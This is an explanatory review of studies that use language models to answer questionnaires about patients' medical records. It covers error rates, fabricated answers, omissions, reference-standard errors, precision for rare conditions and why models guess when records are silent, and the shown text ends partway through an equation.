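# Using a language model to answer questionnaires about medical records: made-up answers, question wording, unasked questions and the "unknown" option

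## What does it mean to have a language model answer a questionnaire about a medical record?

Hospitals keep much of their information about patients as prose. Doctors, nurses and therapists write clinic letters, progress notes, discharge summaries and pathology reports, mainly so that the next colleague can take over the case. Anyone who wants to compare thousands of patients needs a table with one row for each patient and one column for each fact, where each column means the same thing for every patient. Some facts, such as laboratory values, are already in tables like this. Others, such as the strength of a patient's cough or the reason she stopped a treatment, often appear only in the prose.

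Researchers have begun to use a language model to fill in the missing columns. They give the model a patient's record and a questionnaire, which is a fixed list of questions with instructions and permitted answers, and treat its answers as data.

People have long answered questionnaires about medical records by hand, a task called chart abstraction or chart review. *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Data Abstracted from Medical Records* cites reviews of emergency medicine and nursing research in which 25% to 53% of the articles relied on it. *The Adult Changes in Thought (ACT) Medical Records Abstraction Project* (Gatto, Renz and colleagues, 2024) describes how a dementia study in Washington State turns paper and electronic charts into more than 200 data elements per participant. The abstractors follow a manual of over 200 pages, with guidance on conflicting or missing entries and on which source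 takes priority. They must keep to "minimal interpretation", which means recording what is in the chart and adding nothing. Colleagues re-check every chart a new abstractor completes until three in a row reach at least 93% agreement with a certified abstractor. The work is slow, averaging 13.8 hours per participant for about 34 years of records.

Even so, abstractors make mistakes. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008 and estimated that record abstraction had an error rate of 6.57% of fields, compared with 0.14% when two people independently type in the same data. Error rates in individual abstraction studies ranged from 0.7% to nearly 28%. These figures are old, but they matter for judging a model because researchers usually score it against human abstractors' answers, which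 they treat as correct (the reference standard).

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes by repeating this prediction. A prompt is the text someone gives the model. Here, it contains the instructions, the questions, the permitted answers and the record. The following example uses an invented clinic letter.

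> I saw this 61-year-old woman in clinic today. She no longer smokes. Her blood pressure was 152/90. She has stopped taking her tablets because of their cost. I will see her again in three months.

Suppose a researcher asks three questions of this letter and permits the same answers to each: yes, no, or not documented.

| Question | Answer the letter supports |
|---|---|
| Does she smoke now? | No |
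| Has she ever smoked? | Yes |
| Does she have diabetes? | Not documented |

A careful abstractor would make the small inference that she used to smoke, since only someone who has smoked can give it up. The letter contains nothing that settles whether she has diabetes, so on that question it is a silent record. The questionnaire has no question about the cost of the tablets, so it gets no column, though it is perhaps the most useful fact for whoever sees her next.

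### From question to variable

Nardoni, Lippi and colleagues built an early system of this kind in 2024, described in *Towards Automatically Filling Questionnaires from Clinical Records with Large Language Models*. They took questions about deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, from the protocol of a European vaccine-monitoring group. They rewrote each question by hand as a prompt and gave the prompts and published case summaries to three small open models. The best results were 78.3% accuracy on which scan had confirmed the clot and 90.1% on whether it was in the upper or lower body. Asking the model to quote its evidence raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons, sometimes by less than a percentage point and once by almost twenty. In a follow-up, *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models in Filling Clinical Questionnaires*, Nardoni, Hyeraci and colleagues (2025) compared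 models with human experts and concluded that people still have to validate the answers.

Later projects are much bigger but use the same steps. The most fully described is *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on the records of 5,939 patients from a North Carolina health system. A cancer registry is a standing database of cancer cases. Trained registrars fill it in by hand, which takes several hours per case.

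The first step is to choose the questions. Fuchs and colleagues took eight variables from the registries' national data dictionary, including the date of diagnosis and the side of the body where the tumour began. Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes*, drew up 15 features based on the literature and advice from lung specialists. They wanted to predict which intensive-care patients would die or need the ventilator again within seven days of coming off it. A model can also write the questionnaire. Karthikeyan K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *ClinStructor*, had a model propose 20 questions for each of 1,000 admission notes, merged duplicates among the 20,000 questions, and kept the 50 with the highest total importance scores, which the model also assigned.

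Each question needs a value set, the list of answers it permits. In the registry dictionary, the side of the tumour has seven codes and the number of lymph nodes examined has 96. Chaiken and colleagues allowed "Unlabeled" for every feature, and *ClinStructor* allowed "N/A". An unknown option like these gives the model a valid answer when the record does not settle the question.

The choice of reports to include in the record limits what the model can find. The North Carolina patients had a median of 202 reports each, far too many for some of the models to process at once. Fuchs and colleagues kept five types of report, from 60 days before diagnosis to 365 days after it, which reduced the median to 39. Two features of this design made the task easier than a registry's daily work. First, the window depends on a diagnosis date that a registrar had already entered, which a new case would not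 have. Second, the study included only patients who were diagnosed and first treated within one health system, so that the answers should be somewhere in the text. This is a sensible way to test how well a model reads, but it provides little evidence about how a model handles records that don't contain the answer.

Fuchs and colleagues' prompt contained the description of each variable, its allowed values and the official coding instructions, but no worked examples, which is called zero-shot prompting. Few-shot prompting adds some examples. For blood pressure, the most successful prompt in the 2024 system contained three. In two of them the correct reply was "Null", because one patient had a history of hypertension but no current reading, and the other note only called the pressure stable. With that prompt, all three models answered correctly on all 35 records.

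The model returns text, which a program has to parse into a code. Some models returned the definition of a code instead of the code itself. Fuchs and colleagues accepted an exact definition, rejected a partial one, and counted every remaining invalid response as an error. GPT-OSS-120b failed in about a quarter of its attempts to return answers through the required software tool, until the team changed the prompt and extracted the answers from its ordinary text. An empty cell can therefore be the result of a formatting failure unrelated to the patient.

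Finally, someone stores the answer as a variable, often a number, and this step can erase a distinction that the model made correctly. A cuff leak is air escaping around a breathing tube after staff deflate the tube's seal, and the absence of a leak can be a sign of a swollen airway. Chaiken and colleagues coded "present" as 1, and both "absent" and "Unlabeled" as 0. Their model found any mention of a cuff leak for only 152 patients, under 5% of the total, so nearly all the zeros mean that the model found no mention, while a few mean that the leak was absent, a possible warning sign. Combining the two is harmful for some purposes. In a test of clinical risk scores, *Unknown is not normal* (2026) reports 91.2% accuracy when undocumented findings counted as normal, compared with 99.4% for a system that asked about the unknowns that could change the decision.

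The finished column may go into a registry, a single study, or a model that predicts what will happen to the patient. In *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, for example, Fisher, Lakshmi and colleagues (2026) extracted variables for a retrospective study of the causes and treatments of lymphedema, a chronic swelling.

### Answers as inputs to a prediction

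*Paging Dr. GPT* (2025) shows the predictive use at its simplest. The study covered 14,011 first-time admissions to cardiac intensive care, from a research collection of hospital notes called MIMIC-IV. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, received each patient's discharge summary and answered three questions, each with a rating from 1 to 100. One of them concerned the patient's risk of death. The ratings then went into a logistic regression, a standard statistical model of the form

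log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … ,

where p is the probability of the outcome, the x's are facts about the patient, and fitting the model to past cases sets the weights b. The comparison model used only tabular data: age, sex, other illnesses, laboratory results and severity scores. The outcomes were death within 90 days, death within a year, and readmission within 90 days.

The measure of performance was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. Adding the GPT answers to the tabular data raised AUC by 5.1 percentage points on average, which means the model ranked about five more of every hundred such pairs correctly. For one-year mortality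 among women, AUC was 82.3% with the tabular data alone, 84.5% with the GPT answers alone, and 87.1% with both. Among the tenth of patients whom the model ranked at highest risk, the share who went on to have the outcome rose by 29.9 percent.

This is good evidence that the discharge summaries contain something the tables lack, and that a cheap model can extract some of it. It is much weaker evidence that the individual answers are right. AUC depends only on the order of the patients, so doubling everyone's risk would not have changed the score. The regression also rescales its inputs. The model didn't use the scale as the prompt described it either. Eight round numbers account for over 99% of its risk-of-death answers, so the rating is closer to an eight-step grade than to a percentage. The questions also called for judgements and had no "unknown" option. No line in a discharge summary could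 prove a risk rating wrong, but one could prove an answer about diabetes wrong, and a registry that counts diabetics needs each cell to be correct.

Chaiken and colleagues used something closer to a questionnaire of facts, and their gain was smaller, at 1.9 points of AUC for their best models. The gain rose to 5.1 points when they trained only on patients who had respiratory therapy notes. That figure matches the cardiac one by coincidence, and *Paging Dr. GPT* warns against comparing performance across different sets of patients.

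*ClinStructor* instead compares the answers with the full text they came from. The best AUC for predicting death in intensive care from the 50 answers alone was 0.860 with one family of models and 0.869 with another, compared with 0.889 and 0.882 after training directly on the admission notes. So the questionnaire kept most of the information useful for this prediction. It also let Karthikeyan K and colleagues see which facts went into the prediction and leave out any that should not count, such as a patient's race.

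### How far the model resembles a survey respondent

Part of what survey researchers have learned over decades about fixed lists of questions also applies to a model answering questions about medical records. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, explains why the wording is fixed. If people hear different questions, nobody can tell whether differences in their answers come from the people or the questions. The same is true of records. Fixed wording also has a similar drawback in both cases. Interviewers traditionally refused to explain a question, and answers became substantially more valid when researchers let them clarify what the words meant. A model working through thousands of records in a batch can't ask anyone what a question means either, so the prompt has to include any clarification from the start, as the abstractors' manual does.

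Closed answers also have a known drawback, because people tend to pick from the choices offered even when the best answer is not among them. For the invented letter, a value set of just "yes" and "no" would leave no correct way to answer the diabetes question. Krosnick describes respondents who "satisfice", meaning that they settle for an answer that will do. In the extreme case, they take a cue from the question's wording without consulting their memory at all. A prompt that demands a code in every field also pressures a model to answer, which puts it in a comparable position, though not for the same reasons. Krosnick attributes satisficing to the difficulty of the task and the respondent's ability and motivation, and fatigue plays a large part in his account, but a language model does not get tired.

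A language model differs from a survey respondent in where its answers come from. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering into four stages in which the respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, forms a judgement, and selects a response. A language model has never met the patient, so it has no memories of its own to retrieve. It relies on a document that somebody else wrote for another purpose and on general patterns learned in training, which can supply a plausible answer where the document supplies none. In this respect the model is more like a human abstractor than a survey respondent.

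One advantage of this method is that anyone can check a model's answer against the record, whereas a researcher can seldom check whether a respondent has reported her own attitude correctly. But the check cannot show whether the record itself is true. If the woman in the letter told her doctor that she had given up smoking when she had not, the answer "no" would match the record even though she still smokes.

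Models also don't necessarily share the habits of human respondents. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that similar answers from models and people are not evidence that a similar process produced them. Sometimes the answers differ too. People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, a habit called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for this habit in English, German and Polish. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models leaned towards "no" in English. The texts came from law, so the lean may not carry over to clinic letters, but it is reason enough to test corrections from survey research before applying them to models.

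### Four ways for an answer to be wrong

A single accuracy figure lumps together mistakes that have different causes, and the letter helps to separate them.

A fabricated answer states something the record does not support. If nothing in the letter indicates whether the patient has diabetes, the model fabricates an answer by returning either "yes" or "no". The fabricated "no" is harder to catch because most patients do not have diabetes, so the answer will usually be true even though the letter gives no evidence for it.

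In an unsupported inference, the model starts from facts in the record but concludes more than they support. The woman has raised blood pressure and used to take tablets, both common among people with diabetes, so a model might combine the two and answer "yes". This is often hard to distinguish from fabrication, because a reader cannot tell what the answer was based on. Nardoni and colleagues saw clear cases, in which a model worked out the most suitable scan for a patient instead of reporting the one in the record. Their prompt probably encouraged this, because it asked which scan the model "would choose", whereas the original questionnaire asked which scan had confirmed the clot.

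Omission is the opposite failure, in which the record settles the question but the model returns nothing or "not documented". A model that matched only explicit statements might do this with past smoking, because the words "has smoked" never occur in the letter. In the North Carolina study, the stronger models' most frequent invalid response was an empty value, often with the explanation that there was too little information. The two weakest models were more likely to guess. Some of the blanks were presumably omissions, given how the team had selected the patients. Others may have been justified, since a date sometimes appears only in a report's metadata.

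The last error is a wrong choice between conflicting statements. For example, the woman's record might also contain a letter from two years earlier in which another doctor wrote that she smoked ten cigarettes a day. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether she smokes now, it has used the wrong letter, but it has invented nothing and could quote its source. Nardoni and colleagues describe a similar error, in which a record mentioned two kinds of ultrasound, only one of which had established the diagnosis, and the model named the other. Human abstractors have written rules for such cases, covering chronology and which documents take precedence. If the prompt contains no such rule, the choice is left to the model.

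## How often are the answers made up or wrong?

In studies from 2025 and 2026 that scored whole questionnaires against real records, the best model in each gave wrong answers about 3% to 31% of the time. Few of those wrong answers seem to have been invented. In most of the studies that counted fabricated answers separately, they were about 1% of all answers or less. But this rate is usually calculated over all questions, including those the record answers, where a model is unlikely to invent anything, so it understates how often models invent answers when the record has none.

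### Wrong answers of every kind

The lowest error rate comes from *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2026), a study from Stanford's clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. The researchers gave 12 models the latest clinic note of each of 100 patients and asked ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient had been hospitalized for a breathing problem. Three lung specialists answered the same questions separately and then agreed on a reference set of answers. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, which a hospital can run on its own computers, was right 97.5% of the time. The specialists' first answers were right 96.2% of the time on average. Seven of the 12 models did about as well as the specialists, and the weakest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was right 70.2% of the time.

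The instructions were unusually thorough. Plain questions had worked badly, so the team tried longer versions on ten other notes and added rules until GPT-4o got every answer right. The final question about diagnosis lists seven findings that call for a "yes" and four situations that call for a "no", and it gives priority to the doctor's assessment and plan when parts of the note disagree. If the note mentions none of the listed findings, the correct answer is "no", so a model that answered "no" about such a note did not count as making up an answer. This rule suits a clinic looking for patients to enrol in a study, but it means the results cannot show how often a model would have chosen "not documented".

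Accuracy doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly wrong "yes" answers or wrong "no" answers. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds. For gpt-oss-120b, precision was 95.5% and recall 97.0%. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that the right answer was "yes" about a third of the time, and that every 1,000 answers included about 15 wrong "yes" answers and 10 wrong "no" answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave about 11 wrong "yes" answers and 67 wrong "no" answers per 1,000, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave around 270 wrong "yes" answers and 20 wrong "no" answers. A wrong "no" usually means that the model missed something in the note. A wrong "yes" could be a fabrication, an unsupported inference or a misreading, and the Stanford study did not distinguish between these.

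Accuracy varied more between questions than between the leading models. All the models except GPT-3.5 Turbo were nearly perfect on whether the patient had sarcoidosis, which doctors generally diagnose by biopsy and then record plainly. Accuracy was mostly between 80% and 90% on whether breathing symptoms had got worse. Several notes recorded more coughing in one section and "clinically stable" in another, partly because someone had copied text forward from an earlier visit, and the specialists disagreed about these notes too. Accuracy also fell, to 91.1% for gpt-oss-120b, when the model had to name the type of lung disease instead of answering yes or no, although the team had not refined that prompt in the same way. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) reports a much wider spread in cardiac registries, from 96% accuracy on the simplest category of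 question to 62% on the most complex.

A model's score on one questionnaire is a poor predictor of its score on the next. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 97.0% on the lung questions. In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) used it to fill in 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside the womb. The model scored 86.0%, against 98.4% for a research assistant. It got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, but only 77.3% of the fields that called for a choice among set categories, where it had to handle negation and match a doctor's wording to the official term. Errors were concentrated in a few reports, where more than a third of the fields were wrong because the layout was unusual or the text was full of negated and conditional findings. Someone who checked ten reports at random could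 easily miss those.

### How many of the wrong answers are fabricated

Koevorden et al. counted errors most directly. They tested an open model on 1,482 pages of documents from 60 patients' head and neck cancer consultations. Two doctors and the model each extracted 29 categories of information, and six clinical experts then judged 2,555 extracted values. In a blinded comparison, the experts decided whether the model's value matched the doctors' consensus. They then labelled each mismatch as incorrect, incomplete, missing, overcomplete or hallucinated.

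Mismatches were common, and accuracy ranged from 74% for pathology to 90% for patient characteristics. About four of the 2,555 values (0.16%) were hallucinated, and these had little impact. The 68 errors that the experts rated as high-impact were therefore of other kinds, though the experts' ratings varied widely. An invented detail attached to a correct answer may have been classified as "overcomplete", in which case the true number of fabrications is somewhat higher.

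Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, used a scoring scheme that shows where fabricated answers could go unnoticed. They worked with German notes on men who had received radiotherapy for prostate cancer in Tübingen. Study nurses and doctors had already filled in a 61-field form for each man, for a research database. The team developed its prompt on 90 patients and tested it on ten more. They used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and instructed it to return a default value when it could not find the information. The model produced five sets of answers for each note, and the team used the majority answer.

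| Reference standard | Model's answer | Share of test comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A value | The same value | 79.0% |
| "Unknown" | "Unknown" | 4.8% |
| A value | A different value | 8.6% |
| A value | "Unknown" | 2.0% |
| "Unknown" | A value | 3.0% |
| Empty | A value | 2.5% |

The first two rows add up to the headline match of 83.8%. The values in the last two rows may be fabrications or facts that the person filling in the form overlooked. Nachbar and colleagues checked this in the 90 development patients for one field, the date of a baseline score for how well a patient copes with daily life. The model had supplied a date for 24 patients whose forms had none. The notes did contain a date for 23 of them, so the blank was nearly always a human omission, but the model's date was correct for only 14 of the 24. One of its dates was 1 January 1901, apparently the placeholder for missing information.

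The 8.6% of fields with a different value are also hard to classify. The model gave the exact date of diagnosis for only five of the ten test patients. For one of the others, it returned January 2009 where the reference standard had August 2009. Some notes give only part of a date. If a note gives only the year, a nurse or a model that supplies an exact date has partly invented it.

A model can also make up very few answers and still extract data poorly. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, tested Google's MedGemma 3 on 12 fields for 38 patients in New York. Its accuracy averaged 92% on nine fields. The other three, including family history of cancer, each scored zero because the model returned nothing although the reference standard contained values. This brought the overall average down to 69.3%.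 The model's main weakness was omission, and it supplied a value that the reference standard lacked in only 13 of 1,063 cases (1.2%).

All of these rates have a large denominator, so they can mislead anyone whose records often lack the answer. Suppose that the records lack the answer to 50 of 1,000 questions, and the model makes up an answer to ten of those 50. Its fabrication rate is 1% by the usual calculation, but 20% on the 50 questions that the records don't answer. Neuse and colleagues used an even larger denominator, 1,063, because they counted every possible pairing of a field with a value.

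The Tübingen table allows a rough version of the stricter calculation. The reference standard was "Unknown" in 7.8% of all comparisons, and the model gave a value for nearly two in five of these (3.0% of all comparisons). Some of those values were probably in the notes, so this is an upper limit on how often the model made up answers in these fields. The data come from only ten patients.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of reports on operations to remove clots from the brain's arteries, found hallucination rates of 23% to 25%, more than a hundred times the rate in the head and neck study. Nearly 45% of those hallucinations concerned which side the vessel was on, and another 31% concerned which vessel the surgeons had reopened. Writing "left" where the report has "right" is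 a dangerous mistake, but it is a misreading of a fact in the report. One model did describe an artery the report never mentioned, which is fabrication in the strict sense. These were small models writing summaries, a task that leaves more room for invention than choosing from a value set.

Many studies do not count fabrications separately from other errors. Li and colleagues marked a field wrong if the model filled it when the reference standard had "not mentioned", or the reverse, so their 86.0% does not distinguish fabrications from omissions. *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction* treats measuring hallucination as outside its scope and offers precision as indirect evidence. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini had a precision below 60% for HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment, but this figure does not show whether the wrong values were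 made up or taken from the wrong line of the pathology report. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, reviewed 11 studies, most of them on tasks other than reading records, and found that only two had counted hallucinations.

### What has changed since 2023

One of those two, *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores* (Zhang, Jethani and colleagues, 2024), is an early study. The team ran GPT-4 in June 2023 on notes from a New York hospital system and compared it with Llama-2, an open model from Meta. The models had to list every result, with its date, for the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR). The team set some notes aside for tuning and training and scored the models' answers on 722 others. They sorted the MMSE errors by type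 for the 309 notes that two experts had reviewed.

| Error | Llama-2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score invented outright | 27 | 3 |
| Result of another test given as the MMSE | 19 | 17 |
| Wrong date | 23 | 19 |
| Score missed | 25 | Not given |

GPT-4 invented far fewer scores than Llama-2 but mixed up tests and dates almost as often. Adiniaev and colleagues point out that the comparison favours GPT-4, because the experts made the reference standard by correcting GPT-4's answers. Llama-2 received only about the first 3,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each note, so it could not have found a score near the end of a long note.

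In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report a "true-negative rate" of 99.8% for GPT-4 on the CDR, because 532 of the 533 notes for which it returned no CDR score really had none. The term usually means specificity, the share of notes without a score for which the model correctly returns nothing. Specificity is a better measure of how GPT-4 handles such notes, and it can be calculated from the paper's counts. Of the 608 notes with no CDR score, GPT-4 correctly returned nothing for 532, a specificity of 87.5%, and returned a CDR result for the other 76, or one in eight. It also returned an MMSE result for 39 of the 115 notes with no MMSE score, about one in three.

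Most of these were probably real results from another test, since GPT-4's most common mistake was to confuse one test with another and the researchers had selected notes that named at least one cognitive test. But a researcher who asked for CDR scores would have received results for 76 notes that contained no CDR scores.

Some models of that period also invented the evidence for an answer. Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs*, asked two open models, Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct, whether a patient had or was at risk of a certain condition. When a model answered "yes", they asked it for the supporting evidence in the notes, and radiologists then looked for that evidence. On average, 9.4% of Flan-T5's evidence and 4.9% of Mistral-Instruct's was not in the notes. The invented evidence was medically plausible. For one patient with possible demyelination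 (damage to the sheath around nerve fibres), Flan-T5 cited numbness and tingling in the arms and legs, which are signs of the condition but were not in the patient's notes.

Two models gave far fewer wrong answers when the question and the request for evidence were in separate prompts. Ahsan and colleagues sampled 40 notes and asked about conditions that the patients did not have. When one prompt asked for both the answer and an explanation, Flan-T5 answered "no" for only 7.5% of the notes and Mistral-Instruct for 27.9%. When the first prompt asked only for yes or no, and a second asked for evidence only after a "yes", both models answered "no" for all 40 notes. The models also assigned lower probabilities to the words of invented evidence than to those of real evidence. Ranking the evidence by this probability separated real from invented with an AUC above 0.9, so a program could have withheld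 much of the invented evidence.

Later models appear to invent much less. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 100 neurology notes. The model assigned 83 features of the disease that the reference standard lacked, but a second review found no clear hallucination among them and judged 45 probably correct. The others came from missed negations, guesses based on a patient's medication, weak inferences, and past problems recorded as current ones. In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 21 false positives in 864 cases, typically where the wording was vague. The breast cancer reports used in that test were synthetic and may have been tidier than real ones.

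The remaining errors, which are weak inferences, are in one way harder to catch than invented scores. A reviewer who can't find a score in the record can strike it out, but a weak inference is based on a real sentence about a drug, and the reviewer has to decide whether that sentence is enough to support the answer.

Newer or larger models are also not always better at extracting information from medical records. At Stanford, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 92.0% accurate, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 95.5% accurate. The researchers suspect that the newer model's training made it worse at answering with only "yes" or "no" when told to. They had also refined the prompts on GPT-4o, which may have put it at a disadvantage. In Tübingen, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama matched the reference standard in 80% of test comparisons, while the 8-billion-parameter version matched it in 83.8%.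 The larger version also filled in more of the fields that the reference standard left empty.

### Errors in the human answers

People made every reference standard in these studies, so the standards can contain mistakes. Garza and colleagues found a pooled error rate of 6.57% of fields for human abstraction. Similarly, when a medical physicist checked the routine entries for Nachbar and colleagues' ten test patients, about 7.5% needed correcting, most often the dates of diagnosis and of the baseline score. The model disagreed with the corrected values in 16.2% of comparisons, roughly twice the staff's error rate. This comparison slightly favours the staff, because the physicist started from their entries.

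Other studies found much more human error. The two doctors in the head and neck study disagreed on 29% of values. If doctors differ that often, a model that matches their consensus 74% to 90% of the time may be close to the best anyone could do with those questions. In the bowel disease study, four clinicians who reviewed charts by hand matched the reference standard 68% of the time and agreed with each other 70% of the time. The same clinicians reached 89% when they corrected the model's output instead. When independent reviewers agreed with each other, the reference standard matched them in only 81% of cases.

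A disagreement between the model and the reference standard can therefore come from an error in the reference standard. The 45 probably correct answers from GPT-5.2 counted as errors only because the human annotators had left them out, which suggests that some published error rates are too high. But reviewers who check only disagreements can't find mistakes that the model and the human both made, so their review can raise a model's score but not lower it.

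People sometimes do well. Li and colleagues' research assistant made far fewer errors than any of the models, and most of those errors were formatting mistakes, such as reading a three-dimensional measurement correctly but not splitting it across three fields. The Stanford specialists' 96.2% is probably a little too high, because the same three people decided what the right answers were.

A model can misread a phrase the same way in every record that contains it, while different abstractors make different mistakes, some of which cancel out across the dataset. The Stanford models gave almost identical answers in all ten runs at their least random setting, so repeating the questions would rarely have exposed a mistake.

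### Rare conditions

When a condition is rare, an error rate of a few percent can make a column of answers too unreliable to use. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether each of 10,000 patients has a certain disease. How far to trust a "yes" depends on three numbers. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 2%. Sensitivity is the share of those patients for whom the model answers "yes", here 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease for whom it answers "no", here 97%.

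At 2% prevalence, 200 of 10,000 patients have the disease. The model answers "yes" for 190 of those 200 (95%) and for 294 of the 9,800 without the disease (3%).

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 190 | 294 | 484 |
| Model answers "no" | 10 | 9,506 | 9,516 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is 190 / 484, or about 39%, so three in five of the "yes" answers are false. The general formula is

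precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Overall accuracy does not show this. The model is right for 9,696 of the 10,000 patients, or 97%, while a program that answered "no" every time would score 98%. The model's 484 "yes" answers also suggest a prevalence of 4.8% rather than 2%. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct that total, but the correction does not identify the 294 patients in the wrong group.

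Better sensitivity would barely help. Even if the model found all 200 patients, precision would rise only to about 40%. Cutting the false "yes" answers by 90%, which would bring specificity to 99.7%, would raise precision to 87%. Specificity therefore matters more than sensitivity when a condition is rare, but the studies above seldom report it.

The same arithmetic applies to the good results from Stanford, where the correct answer was "yes" about a third of the time. The figures for gpt-oss-120b imply a specificity of nearly 98%. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity for a condition that affects 2% of patients, its precision would fall from 95.5% to just under 50%. Its specificity might be higher in practice, because many notes would contain nothing resembling the condition, but a researcher would have to measure that.

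The cognitive scores show the effect in real notes. Of the 710 notes in the final analysis, 102 contained a CDR score. GPT-4 returned a CDR result for 177 notes, but 76 of those (43%) contained no CDR score. Zhang and colleagues put its precision at 48.3% for the CDR and 82.9% for the MMSE. Yet GPT-4 returned a result for a third of the notes without an MMSE score, compared with an eighth of those without a CDR score. Its MMSE answers were more often correct mainly because more than four-fifths of the notes contained an MMSE score.

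## Why does a model answer when the record is silent?

GPT-4 was probably confusing one test with another in most of the cases where it returned MMSE results for notes that had none. Such confusion is less likely with the invented clinic letter, which doesn't mention diabetes, blood sugar or any diabetes drug. A model may still answer "yes" or "no" when a researcher asks whether the woman has diabetes. This can happen for several reasons, which have different remedies.

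### No correct answer on the list

The simplest reason is that the questionnaire allows only "yes" or "no". When the record supports neither, a model that follows its instructions has to make up an answer, even if it has read the record perfectly. A human abstractor could leave the field blank or ask a supervisor, but a program that accepts only those two codes will reject any other answer from the model.

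Readers of the finished column then can't tell whether the letter ruled out a disease or never mentioned it, as with the cuff leaks. Researchers can avoid the false claim by defining "no" as "not mentioned", as the Stanford lung clinic did for some of its questions, but then a "no" doesn't show whether the patient has the disease.

Adding an unknown option solves this particular problem, though a model may still not choose it, for the reasons below.

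### The usual answer for such a patient

Language models learn from their training text which facts tend to occur together, so they can produce a likely answer about a patient from very little information. Kim, Jeong and colleagues describe models' tendency to propose diagnoses and treatments that are over-represented in their training data in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. They compare it to availability bias in doctors, who lean towards diagnoses that they remember easily or have seen recently. The resemblance is only in the results, because a model's errors come from statistical correlations in its training data rather than from mental shortcuts, emotion and the limits of memory, as doctors' biases do.

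Guesses of this kind are hard to notice because they are usually true. Suppose that 400 letters don't mention diabetes and that 10% of those patients have it. A model that always answers "no" will be right for 360 patients and wrong for 40. Checking its answers against blood tests would show 90% accuracy, even though none of the letters supports an answer.

A record that contains some relevant facts can also look more complete than it is. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with clinical scores such as CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. CHADS₂ gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for a previous stroke. A score of two or more counts as high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure is therefore at high risk whatever the missing facts are. A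 patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are missing, could score anything from 1 to 4, so the available facts don't show whether the patient is at high risk.

Watanabe and colleagues showed models pairs of short cases, one settled and one not, and asked which was settled. They then added one more relevant fact to the unsettled case, which still left it unsettled. With Claude Opus 4.5 at its highest reasoning setting, errors rose from 12.5% to 23.3%. With GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, they rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, too small a change to rule out chance. An irrelevant sentence of the same length had little effect on either model at these settings. By analogy, the blood pressure reading and smoking history in the letter might make a model more willing to answer the diabetes question, though neither settles it. However, Watanabe and colleagues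 used synthetic cases and made the models pick one of two. They did not test whether the same thing happens when a model reads a single record.

### Rewards for guessing

The best-known explanation is that developers train and select models in ways that reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, compares a model to a student taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer. The argument has two parts, one for each main stage of training.

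In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, its rate of producing errors is at least about twice its error rate at the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid. A model can learn to judge spelling well because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that has hardly ever seen a person's birthday can't tell the right date from the other 364. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

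Later training is supposed to correct such errors, and the second part of the argument explains why some of them survive. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points, a right one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, then answering earns on average

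p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c.

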